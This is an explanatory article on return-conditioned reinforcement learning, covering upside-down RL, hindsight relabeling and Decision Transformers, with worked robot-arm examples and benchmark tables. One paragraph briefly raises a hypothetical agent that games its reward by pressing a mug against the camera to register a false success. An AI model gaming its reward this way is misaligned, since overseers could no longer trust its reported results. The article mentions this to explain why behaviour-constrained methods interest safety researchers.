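# Return-Conditioned Sequence Models: Getting Agents by Conditioning Predictors on Success

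## How a prediction of behavior becomes a policy

A return-conditioned sequence model predicts an agent's next action from the agent's current situation and how well the episode turned out. In training, both inputs come from records of finished episodes. To use the model as a controller, an engineer gives it a new situation, fills in a good result as though the episode had already ended well, and carries out whatever action the model predicts.

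The idea belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents act step by step and collect numerical rewards. Since 2019 it has gone by several names, including upside-down reinforcement learning, reward-conditioned policies and the Decision Transformer. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, treat these as one family. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, also includes the common practice of fine-tuning a language model on its own high-scoring answers. The same short probability argument applies to all of these methods.

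### A robot arm and its records

Suppose a robot arm moves mugs from a tray to a shelf. At each step, its controller receives an observation, such as a camera image, and issues an action. The state is the full description of the situation at that moment. When a single observation leaves out part of the state, engineers often use the whole history so far as the state. Every mug that ends up standing on the shelf earns a reward of 1.

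Each tray is one episode. Its trajectory is the ordered record of its observations, actions and rewards, and its return, written g, is the sum of the rewards. If three of the five mugs on a tray reach the shelf, the return is 3. Once two of those mugs are on the shelf, the return-to-go (the sum of the rewards still to come) is 1.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written π(a|s). The policy does not settle the trajectory by itself, since a mug can slip out of a perfectly good grip. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly write the probability of a whole trajectory as a product in which the policy and the environment take turns:

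P(trajectory) = P(s₁) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × P(s₃|s₂,a₂) × …

The usual goal of reinforcement learning is the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of g over the trajectories that this product generates.

Suppose the arm has been running for months under an old control program, with human operators occasionally taking over by remote control. The program and operators together make up the behavior policy π₀, which is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the data. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the task involves one mug and one decision, whether to grip the mug from above (action A) or by the handle (action B). The old controllers chose A 80% of the time and B 20%. Gripping from above gets the mug onto the shelf in 10% of attempts, and gripping by the handle does so in 60%.

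*Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course gives the standard definitions of three more quantities. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy. With a single mug the return is either 1 or 0, so the value is the chance of success, which under π₀ is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. It is 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B. The advantage is the Q-value minus the value. It is −0.1 for A and +0.4 for B, so B is much better than the old controllers' average.

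### Copying the records

The simplest use of the records is behavior cloning. An engineer trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, as one would train an image classifier, and lets the model's predictions drive the arm. The training doesn't use rewards. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this old technique to Pomerleau. Its performance depends entirely on the quality of the data. A perfect clone of the mug controllers grips from above 80% of the time and succeeds 20% of the time, just as they did.

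Offline reinforcement learning uses the same fixed dataset, without new trials, but aims to do better than the behavior in it. Levine and colleagues discuss medicine as one use, since nobody would let a half-trained policy experiment on patients, but hospitals hold long treatment histories. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) explains that imitation does no better on poor data than whoever generated it, while offline reinforcement learning can still use the rewards to extract a good policy.

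To outperform the recorded behavior, the learner has to act differently from it, so it has to estimate what would have happened if the old controllers had done something else. Levine and colleagues point out that standard machine-learning tools are weak at this because they can be expected to be accurate only on inputs that resemble the training data.

Return-conditioned models fall between behavior cloning and reinforcement learning. They are trained as in behavior cloning, but with the outcome as an extra input. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, classifies them as a separate branch of offline reinforcement learning, alongside methods that learn values and methods that learn a model of the environment.

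### The reweighting formula

For every step in the records, the model receives the state and the return that the trajectory went on to get, and it outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the model so as to minimize

− Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g),

where the sum runs over all steps of all trajectories. The penalty is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the action the old controller in fact took. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the minimum lies at the true conditional frequency: of all the times π₀ was in state s and the episode ended with return g, the fraction in which it had chosen a.

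Bayes' rule turns that fraction into something more informative. Write "outcome" for whatever the model is conditioned on. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(a | s, outcome) = P(a and outcome | s) / P(outcome | s).

The numerator splits into the chance that the old controllers took action a in state s, which is π₀(a|s), times the chance that the outcome followed once they had. Therefore

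**π(a | s, outcome) = π₀(a|s) × P(outcome | s, a) / P(outcome | s).**

The conditioned policy is the old behavior with each action reweighted by how often the outcome followed it. An action gains probability if the outcome followed it more often than average and loses probability if the outcome followed it less often. The denominator is that average, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

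The outcome can be many things. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive the formula for an exact value of the return. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, derive it for tasks such as reaching a particular place. Russo works with plain success or failure, and there the formula takes its tidiest form. The chance of success from a state is the value, and the chance of success after an action is the Q-value, so the success-conditioned policy, written π₊, is

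π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s) = π₀(a|s) × (1 + advantage / V(s)).

"Success conditioning" means acting on π₊, that is, acting as the behavior policy did in the episodes that succeeded. An engineer can aim for this policy either by giving the model the outcome as an input or by discarding the failed episodes and cloning the rest.

The Q-value in this formula belongs to π₀, so it measures how well an action turned out when the *old controllers* handled everything that came after it. If the handle grip were excellent but the operators usually dropped the mug on the way to the shelf, the records would show few successes after B. The formula would then reduce B's weight, even though B could be the best choice for a controller that carried the mug more reliably.

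### The two grips, worked through

A thousand attempts under the behavior policy look like this on average:

| Grip | Attempts | Successes | Share of attempts (π₀) | Share of successes (π₊) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from above | 800 | 80 | 80% | 40% |
| B, by the handle | 200 | 120 | 20% | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

The overall success rate is 20%. Among the 200 successes, 120 used the handle, so a model that has learned these records and is conditioned on "success" predicts B with probability 60%. The formula gives the same answer. It multiplies A's probability by 0.1/0.2, which lowers it from 80% to 40%, and B's by 0.6/0.2, which raises it from 20% to 60%.

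If the arm acts on that prediction, it succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40, twice the old rate, and only the condition has changed. With "failure" as the condition, the same model would choose A 90% of the time and succeed in only 15% of attempts.

Always choosing grip B would succeed 60% of the time. The conditioned policy does worse because it reproduces the mix of actions found among past successes, and 80 of those 200 successes came from A, the worse grip. A produced that many only because the old controllers used it so often.

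The engineer could close the gap here by always taking the most probable action, since that is B after conditioning. But if the old controllers had used A 95% of the time, A would account for about three quarters of all successes. Taking the most probable action would then mean gripping from above every time, for a success rate of 10%, which is worse than the old controllers managed. A mediocre action used often can produce more of the successes than a good action used rarely. In general, how much one round of conditioning gains depends on how far the actions differ in their results.

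### What ordinary reinforcement learning does with the same records

OpenAI's *Part 2* sorts the methods that learn without a model of the environment into two main approaches. Q-learning estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy and then takes the action with the highest one. It relies on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. Leaving aside the discount that many versions apply to later rewards, the condition is

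Q*(s,a) = expected reward now + expected value of the largest Q*(s′,a′) in the next state s′.

Solving this means working backwards from later states to earlier ones, which is called dynamic programming. The mug example has only one decision, so no working backwards is needed. Q-learning compares 0.1 with 0.6, picks B every time and succeeds 60% of the time. Taking the largest value in the equation also corrects for the clumsy operators described earlier, because it values the handle grip assuming that the best available actions follow it.

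Policy optimization, the other approach, adjusts the policy directly. If p is the probability of choosing B, the expected success rate is 0.1 + 0.5p. The slope is always positive, so following the gradient raises p until it reaches 1. Each adjustment normally requires new trials with the latest policy, which an offline dataset cannot provide.

Both approaches therefore end at B. In Eysenbach and colleagues' terms, outcome-conditioned models train on a prediction objective, but the goal is a control objective, which is to make the outcome as likely as possible. In the mug example, this difference lowers the probability of the outcome by 20 percentage points.

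The reason to accept such a loss is that value estimates from a fixed dataset can be unreliable. Suppose the dataset contained one more attempt, in which an operator successfully lifted a mug by its rim (call this action C). The estimated Q-value of C would be 1.0, based on a single try. A naive Q-learner would then always pick C, whether or not the rim is a good place to grip. The success-conditioned policy would pick C once in 201 attempts, because C accounts for one of the 201 successes. Designers of offline value-learning methods know this problem well, and the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the field as value learning with conservatism added, so that the learned policy avoids actions the data do not support.

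Researchers also had a practical motive for using supervised learning (training a model to match recorded answers). It tends to be stable and to improve with more computing power, while deep reinforcement learning results are, according to Brandfonbrener and colleagues, sensitive to settings and hard to replicate. OpenAI similarly criticizes Q-learning for training towards self-consistency and only indirectly towards good performance, which can go wrong in many ways. A method that only needs to predict the next action could also adopt the methods of language modeling wholesale, as the Decision Transformer did by treating a trajectory like a sentence and the desired return like a prompt.

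AI safety researchers were also interested, because an agent that stays close to observed behavior may be easier to predict than one that searches freely for reward. For example, pressing a mug against the camera lens might happen to register as a success. An agent that searches freely may discover this and then do it every time. But no operator ever did it, so π₀ gives it probability zero, and reweighting leaves it at zero. A real network only approximates the formula, however, and can still behave strangely in situations unlike its training data.

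## Upside-down reinforcement learning and relabeling goals in hindsight

The reweighting formula is undefined if no recorded episode succeeded, because its denominator is zero. An untrained agent usually starts with no successes. Hindsight relabeling avoids this problem by changing what counts as the outcome.

Suppose an engineer tells a robot arm to slide a mug along a counter to the 50-centimeter mark, but the arm pushes too gently and the mug stops at 30 centimeters. A learner that receives only a reward of 0 learns almost nothing from this attempt. But the same push was a good way to reach 30, so the engineer can change the episode's goal to 30 and store it as a correct example. Relabeling a thousand missed pushes this way gives a thousand demonstrations, each for the position where the mug stopped. A network trained on them may learn how distance depends on force, and so produce a good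 push for 50.

### Two uses of a relabeled failure

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) fed relabeled episodes to learners that estimate Q-values. In the simplest version, each step is stored in the learner's memory twice, once with the intended goal and once with the goal the episode reached, along with the reward for that goal. The learner then solves the Bellman equation as usual, with the goal as an extra input. A step taken in pursuit of one goal is valid evidence about any other, because the goal influences which actions the agent takes but not how the world responds to them.

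The simplest test used a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a target. With 50 bits there are about a quadrillion possible rows, so an agent acting at random will practically never receive any other reward. Deep Q-learning alone solved the task with up to 13 bits, and with relabeling it solved it with 50. In the harder tests, a simulated robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck, and lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG, a method that trains a policy against learned Q-values, solved none of these tasks alone but nearly mastered all three with relabeling. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noise added to its observations.

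Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, kept the relabeling but dropped the Q-values. In their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, the agent repeatedly attempts a goal with its current policy, the program relabels the episode, and the network trains to predict the recorded actions from the state, the goal and, optionally, the number of steps remaining. Any two moments in an episode give a training example, because the action at step t was a way of getting to the state the agent reached h steps later. An episode of 50 steps yields more than 1,200 examples.

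In hindsight experience replay, the learner uses relabeled steps as evidence but still has to work out the best action, whereas in goal-conditioned supervised learning it copies the recorded action. Copying makes sense partly because Ghosh and colleagues define success as being at the goal when the episode ends. An episode in which the mug wanders before stopping at 30 centimeters is therefore still a correct example, though it would be a bad one if the aim were to get there quickly.

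Ghosh and colleagues compared their loop with a value-based learner that used hindsight relabeling and with PPO, a policy-optimization method. Their loop matched or beat both on four of five simulated tasks and lost narrowly to PPO on the fifth, opening a door. It was also less sensitive to network size and update frequency. Learning was much slower when they collected all the data with a fixed policy, so collecting new data with the updated policy mattered as well as the relabeling.

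### Turning the return into a command

Relabeling also works for rewards, because every episode is a correct example of how to earn the return it earned. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) bases its entire learning method on this fact. Its network reverses a Q-function by taking a desired return as input and outputting an action. The network's commands have the form "get so much reward within so much time", and a history of 1,000 steps contains about half a million examples of such commands, one for every pair of time steps.

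Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into a working algorithm. The network approximates what they call a behavior function. In a small world one could compute it by counting stretches of past episodes, or segments:

B(a | s, g, h) = (number of segments from s that last h steps, earn g and begin with action a) / (number of segments from s that last h steps and earn g).

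This is the conditional frequency from the previous section with a deadline, or desired horizon, added. The deadline can change which action fits the command. In the paper's toy example, one action earns a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the only move gives a reward of -1, while another action earns 1 and ends the episode. The second action achieves the command "1 in one step", and the first achieves "1 in two steps".

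The full algorithm runs as follows, with the settings they used for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down on a pad:

1. The agent plays 50 episodes with random actions. A replay buffer (a store of past episodes) keeps the 600 with the highest returns seen so far.
2. The program picks random steps from episodes in the buffer. For each one, the network receives the state, the return-to-go and the number of steps left, and trains to predict the action taken, with the same logarithmic loss as before. The general method can use any segment, but these experiments used only segments that run to the end of an episode.
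3. The program takes the 100 best episodes and computes the mean and standard deviation of their returns. The new desired return is a random number between the mean and one standard deviation above it, and the desired horizon is the episodes' average length. If those returns average 150 with a standard deviation of 30, the new commands ask for between 150 and 180.
4. The agent plays 20 episodes under such commands. After every step the program subtracts the reward just received from the desired return, and one step from the horizon. A command for 180 in 300 steps becomes, after a reward of 5, a command for 175 in 299.
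5. The new episodes go into the buffer and the process returns to step 2.

The loss does not favor high returns. Returns can rise because the buffer drops poor episodes and the commands are set slightly above the average return of the best recent episodes. Randomness in the agent's actions must then produce some episodes with higher returns.

Lunar Lander gives negative rewards, and subtracting one raises the desired return, sometimes beyond what is achievable, so Srivastava and colleagues capped it during evaluation. Another problem was that the network could reach a low loss early in training with outputs that hardly depended on the command. Appending the command to the state gave very inconsistent results, so they switched to layers in which the command multiplies the signals coming from the state, which makes the output more likely to depend on the command.

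### The first experiments

Srivastava and colleagues tuned every method on every task and ran each 20 times. The baselines were DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), DDPG, and three methods that adjust a policy directly (A2C, TRPO and PPO).

| Task | Baselines | Result of upside-down reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | DQN, A2C | Solved, with average returns above 200; level with DQN, behind A2C |
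| Take Cover (dodging fireballs, seen as video) | DQN, A2C | Comfortably ahead of both |
| Swimmer (a three-link robot in fluid) | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | Ahead of TRPO and PPO, level with DDPG |
| Inverted double pendulum | TRPO, PPO, DDPG | Much slower; most runs reached the maximum of about 9,300, some never solved the task |

These were easy benchmarks even in 2019, and the researchers described them as solved problems. The results were more interesting when they withheld all reward until the last step of each episode. Most baselines became unstable, slowed down or failed. A2C was the only baseline that did well on the delayed version of Lunar Lander, and only with a few of the settings they tried. The upside-down agents kept much of their performance, and on the pendulum they improved. Each of their training examples pairs an action with the reward earned over the rest of the episode, so the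 timing of the reward matters much less than it does in Q-learning, which passes value estimates back from one step to the one before.

"Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning" also tested whether trained agents achieved the returns requested of them. For one Lunar Lander agent, the correlation between requested and obtained returns was about 0.98. Two agents trained on the delayed-reward version differed only in their random seed, but one followed its commands closely while the other scored above 200 for nearly every command, including many that requested less. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to follow commands.

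Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) independently arrived at nearly the same algorithm in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They tested one version that conditions on the return and another that conditions on an estimated advantage. The advantage version did better on every benchmark and reached 238 on Lunar Lander. They report around 150 for upside-down reinforcement learning on that task. That figure probably comes from an early version of the experiments, since the revised paper on upside-down reinforcement learning reports averages above 200.

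Their test on fixed datasets is harder to explain away. Trained on a million steps from a half-trained policy, the return version did about as well as behavior cloning, so conditioning on return didn't help. The advantage version outperformed the policy that had produced the data, but it needed a learned value function, which upside-down reinforcement learning was meant to avoid. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the return version trains on the return-to-go but holds the target fixed while acting, which may have hurt its performance. If it had already shelved two of five mugs, its target would still be five, though only three remained.

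### Asking for more than last time

When a command requests an exact return, a higher one would usually be acceptable too. Schmidhuber proposed an extra input that changes the command to "more than this much". An episode that earned 100 is then also a correct example of earning more than 50 or more than 75. Setting the number to the last return, or to the best so far, makes the command a request to improve on it.

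Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, tested commands for a return below, equal to, or above a given value. They made training examples by pairing finished episodes at random and comparing their returns. In their first test, the agent pulled one of six levers, and lever i always gave a reward of i. When asked for exactly 4, the trained agent mostly pulled lever 4. It favored lever 3 when asked for less than 4 and lever 6 when asked for more.

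In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the pattern was nearly the reverse. "More than" produced returns only slightly above the number given, while "less than" produced returns far below it. Both agents followed their commands, but many returns can satisfy such a command, and which ones an agent produces depends on its training data. Ashley and colleagues suspect that the replay buffer caused the difference. In the lever task it held only the last 100 episodes, which came to be mostly high payouts, whereas in CartPole it kept every episode. That fits the reweighting formula, whose result depends on the mix of actions in the data.

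### How relabeled imitation can make an agent worse

Eysenbach and colleagues showed that repeating the loop does not always help, even though every relabeled episode is a correct example. Eysenbach and co-author Sergey Levine had also worked on goal-conditioned supervised learning.

Relabeling pools the episodes from all goals, so the behavior policy π₀ in the formula is an average of the agent's policies for every goal. Conditioning on a goal improves on that average, but the agent's previous policy for that goal may have been much better than the average. Each round therefore consists of an averaging step, which can make the policy worse, and a reweighting step, which recovers some of the loss.

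To see the loss, suppose the arm has to slide mugs to the left or right end of the counter, with both commands equally common. Stroke A sends the mug left 60% of the time and right 40%, and stroke B does the reverse. The arm has already learned to use A for 90% of left commands and B for 90% of right commands, so its success rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%.

Half of the pooled episodes used A. Among the episodes in which the mug went left, 60% used A, so the new policy for "left" chooses A only 60% of the time. Its success rate is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. The next round starts from the same even mix and produces the same policy. More data or a larger network would not raise this rate, even though always choosing A would succeed 60% of the time.

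Eysenbach and colleagues built a counterexample with one state, two tasks and continuous actions, in which a single round of imitating relabeled data lowered returns by about 13%. In another, with three tasks and three actions, repeated rounds found the best policy for one task but made performance on the other two worse than at the start. Ghosh and colleagues had proved that imitating relabeled data leads to the best policy, but their proof assumes that outcomes aren't random and that the data cover every action. When outcomes are random, an episode in which stroke B happened to send the mug left counts as a demonstration of going left, even though B was the wrong choice.

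The averaging does no harm if different goals take the agent through different states, and it can help if the goals require similar actions. The averaging disappears if the engineer commands only one outcome. Upside-down reinforcement learning comes close to this because it requests returns from a narrow, high range.

For agents that do need many goals, Eysenbach and colleagues proposed a correction. Alongside the goal-conditioned model, the engineer trains a second model by plain behavior cloning on the pooled data. Then

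new policy ∝ old policy for this goal × (goal-conditioned model / cloned model).

The ratio is proportional to the Q-value, so multiplying the old policy by it reweights the actions without the averaging. In the mug example, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for A and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for B. Multiplying these by the old probabilities of 90% and 10% and rescaling gives a policy that chooses A about 93% of the time. Success rises slightly, to 58.6%, and approaches 60% with further rounds. The convergence proof also required discarding relabeled episodes that the policy for the achieved goal would have been much more or less likely to produce. They left this step out of their main experiments and found they didn't need it.

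How much the correction matters depends on the data. On the tasks from the earlier goal-reaching work, the median gain was only 3%. It was 149% when the researchers skewed the data towards poor actions, and 62% when they skewed the distribution of goals. They suspect that the standard benchmarks happened to be easy because their data were close to uniform. Logs from a working robot are unlikely to be as uniform, because the robot gets some requests far more often than others. Work continues on the mathematics of when such loops converge, including *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) and *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026).

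### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent current uses imitate successes, mostly without explicit commands. Russo gives several examples. STaR trains a language model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning reached the right answer, and the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used the same strategy to stabilize reinforcement learning. In robotics, automatic success detectors select which of its own attempts a robot should copy. Goal and reward conditioning have also become teaching material. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents them as a way to learn from demonstrations that are mediocre or come from related tasks.

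Upside-down reinforcement learning in its original form remains a smaller line of research. In *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators*, Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues (2025) trained a network that takes a desired return and outputs all the weights of a second network, which controls the agent. They compared it with GoGePo, an earlier generator that uses an extra network to estimate how well its policies will do. Their simpler method matched GoGePo on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with a mean return of 2,070, but fell short on Swimmer, scoring 300 against GoGePo's 320. On an inverted pendulum, it reached the maximum return of 1,000 but took longer than GoGePo.

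Averaging is a danger here too. If the buffer holds two very different controllers that earn the same return, the generator will tend towards the mean of their weights, and a controller with those weights may earn a very different return. Di Ventura and colleagues rarely saw this happen. They tentatively suggest that the generator settles early on one way of arranging the weights, so controllers with similar returns also end up with similar weights.

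## Decision Transformers: a sequence model told what return to achieve

In upside-down reinforcement learning, the network chooses an action from the current state and a command. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) adds the recent history to these inputs and uses a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It trains the network once on a fixed dataset instead of repeating a cycle of practice and retraining, so it is an offline reinforcement learning method.

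### How to build one

A transformer takes in a sequence of vectors, called tokens. At each position, its attention layers mix in information from other positions, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. A causal mask limits the mixing to the current and earlier positions, so the network has no access to the answer it must predict.

Chen and colleagues turn a trajectory into such a sequence by writing three tokens for every time step:

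g₁, s₁, a₁, g₂, s₂, a₂, g₃, s₃, a₃, …

Here gₜ is the return-to-go at step t, sₜ is the state and aₜ is the action. The network receives the last K steps as 3K tokens, where K is the context length. Chen and colleagues set K to 20 for simulated walking robots, 30 for most Atari games and 50 for Pong.

Three learned linear layers, one for each kind of token, convert returns, states and actions into vectors of 128 numbers. Images pass through a small convolutional network instead. The model then adds the same learned time-step vector to all three tokens of each step. After three transformer layers (six for Atari), a final layer converts the output at each state token into a predicted action. The attention mask limits the inputs to that prediction to the current return-to-go, the current state and everything earlier.

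For discrete actions, such as joystick moves, the loss is the logarithmic loss from the first section. For continuous actions, such as motor torques, it is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. The best prediction under a squared loss is the average action, so the network learns this average instead of a full distribution. If half the successful operators steered a mug to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, the average action would steer it into the obstacle. The history can help, since it may show which way the current episode is going.

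The run-time loop resembles the one in upside-down reinforcement learning, without the deadline:

1. The engineer sets a target return for the episode, and the program enters it with the first state.
2. The network predicts an action and the agent carries it out.
3. The program subtracts the reward received from the target, appends the new target and the new state, drops anything older than K steps, and returns to step 2.

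Suppose a robot arm has a tray of five mugs, attempts one mug per step and earns a reward of 1 for each mug that reaches the shelf. The context length is 2, and the engineer requests a return of 4.

| Step | Network input | What happens | Reward | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, s₁ | The first mug reaches the shelf | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 2 | 4, s₁, a₁, 3, s₂ | The second mug slips | 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
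| 3 | 3, s₂, a₂, 3, s₃ | The third mug reaches the shelf | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

At step 3 the arm has three mugs left and a target of 3, so the network predicts what the old controllers did in episodes where every remaining mug reached the shelf. At step 1 it could also draw on episodes with one failure. The subtraction therefore makes the target more demanding after a mistake.

### The original results

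Chen and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. For Atari, they used 500,000 of the 50 million steps recorded as a Q-learning agent learned each game. Atari scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional gamer's score.

The second kind came from D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, and used three simulated robots that run or hop (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker), with three datasets for each. The "medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as an expert. The "medium-replay" data contain everything an agent did on its way to medium skill, and the "medium-expert" data come in equal parts from a medium policy and an expert one. Scores are scaled so that 100 is expert performance.

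In the third task, Key-to-Door, the agent passes through a room with a key, an empty room and a room with a door. It earns a reward at the door only if it picked up the key. The data came from agents acting at random.

The main competitor was conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the dataset.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
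| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| D4RL, mean of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 |
| Key-to-Door, 1,000 episodes | 71.8% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| Key-to-Door, 10,000 episodes | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

The Atari scores are averages of only three runs, and the Breakout runs differed widely. The lead over CQL on D4RL was measured against scores that Chen and colleagues had copied from CQL's original paper. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) reran CQL on a corrected version of the data, and it averaged about 81 across the same nine datasets, ahead of the Decision Transformer.

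The Key-to-Door result is easier to explain. Every successful episode includes picking up the key, so conditioning on success favors picking it up in the first room. Q-learning has to pass the value of the key back through the empty room one step at a time. Cloning only the successful episodes worked about as well as the transformer, with success rates of 69.9% and 95.1% on the two datasets.

When Chen and colleagues moved all the reward in Hopper's medium-expert episodes to the last step, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the Decision Transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3.

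### Requested and achieved returns

Chen and colleagues also varied the target return and compared it with the return the agent earned. The two were highly correlated on every task and nearly matched on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On those three tasks, one network could perform badly, moderately or well depending on the target it was given.

The robot plots used medium-replay data, which contain many levels of skill. Emmons and colleagues ran a similar test with a simpler return-conditioned network on Walker's medium-expert data, which contain only two levels. A target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The network reproduced one or the other of the two recorded policies, and never a level of skill between them.

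More recent measurements are even less favorable. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested several variants of the Decision Transformer with 30 episodes per target. They found large gaps between requested and achieved returns, and on HalfCheetah the target made almost no difference. Since HalfCheetah was one of the best cases in the original plot, how well the target return controls the agent clearly depends on the data and training details.

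### Return conditioning without a transformer

The Decision Transformer changed several things at once, so its scores alone do not show whether the transformer, the history or the target return was responsible.

Emmons and colleagues removed the first two. Their network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and received only the current state and an outcome. One version used the average reward over the rest of the episode as the outcome. It scored an average of 54.7 over twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, including three of random behavior, compared with 57.0 for the Decision Transformer and 63.0 for CQL.

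The choice of what to condition on mattered much more. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a place in a maze. Conditioning on reward gave an average score of 25.6 and the Decision Transformer scored 19.8, but conditioning on the goal's location gave 53.5. In a simulated kitchen with several chores, switching from reward to goal raised the score from 1.0 to 54.0. The comparison somewhat favors goals, because conditioning on them requires the engineer to know what the reward stands for, while the other methods only receive its value.

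The simple network also needed careful tuning. It had to be larger than usual for reinforcement learning because it represents both good and bad behavior. That may explain why Kumar, Peng and Levine had found return conditioning no better than plain cloning. Prediction error was also a poor guide to choosing the settings. In the kitchen environment, networks with nearly identical error on held-out data achieved returns that differed by a factor of up to 1.4. Emmons and colleagues also tuned the target return for each task, as Chen and colleagues had done. Such tuning requires trials in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

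An even simpler method is to discard the worse episodes and clone the rest. Chen and colleagues found that cloning the best 10% of the data matched Decision Transformer on D4RL, averaging 56.7 to Decision Transformer's 56.1 when they included a fourth robot. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the comparison with all reward moved to the end of the episode. Filtered cloning scored higher on seven of nine datasets and averaged 78.2 to Decision Transformer's 75.4. The runs varied enough that this is close to a tie, but the cloned network had half as many parameters and trained in a third of the time. Omori and colleagues give the same explanation as the first section, that conditioning and filtering aim for the same policy when the outcome is pass-or-fail.

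Filtering worked badly on the small Atari datasets. Cloning the best 10% of the data scored 2.5 on Pong, against 106.1 for the Decision Transformer. A network that learns from images probably needs the poor episodes too, at least to learn what the game looks like. The Decision Transformer also did much worse on Atari without the history. With a context length of 1, its score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. Chen and colleagues suggest that past actions help the network identify which of the many policies in the data it is continuing.

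### When each method does better

Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) made the most systematic comparison in *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* They trained Decision Transformers, CQL and behavior cloning on the D4RL robots and on a simulated arm that lifts and places objects, scoring the arm by success rate.

| Data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behavior cloning |
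|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, reward at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| D4RL, all reward at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Arm, machine-generated data, reward at the end | 88.2% | 30.0% | 57.2% |
| Arm, one skilled human | 83.1% | 45.6% | 91.3% |
| Arm, least skilled humans | 52.4% | 5.8% | 59.5% |

CQL did better than the Decision Transformer when rewards were frequent but far worse when they came only at the end. Cloning did best on human demonstrations, even those from the least skilled group. The arm experiments used a context length of 1, so the Decision Transformer's advantage over cloning on machine-generated data could not have come from seeing earlier timesteps.

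Bhargava and colleagues then sorted the D4RL episodes by return and trained on different fractions of them. CQL reached its best score with about the top 5% of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about the top 20% to reach its own. Adding worse episodes sometimes hurt CQL but never the Decision Transformer, which can use the return to distinguish good episodes from bad ones.

They also compared the methods on robot arm tasks of increasing length. When trained on expert demonstrations, cloning's performance dropped the least as tasks got longer, followed by the Decision Transformer's and then CQL's. When they added an equal amount of random behavior to the training data, the Decision Transformer did best and cloning did poorly.

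Small differences in such tables deserve little weight. Cloning averages 38.7 on the nine D4RL datasets here, 46.4 in Chen and colleagues' table, and about 52 in Emmons and colleagues', so tuning a baseline can change its score by more than many of the reported gaps between methods.

### Letting the model choose its own target

A fixed target return is awkward for an agent that plays many games, since a good return in one may be impossible in another. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) solved this by training the network to predict returns as well as actions. The return comes after the observation in the sequence, so the network first predicts the likely return and then predicts an action given a return.

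Sampling from the predicted returns would merely reproduce the mixed skill in the data. At every step, the program therefore tilts the prediction towards high values before it samples a target:

P(target g) ∝ P(g | history) × exp(κ × (g − g_low) / (g_high − g_low)).

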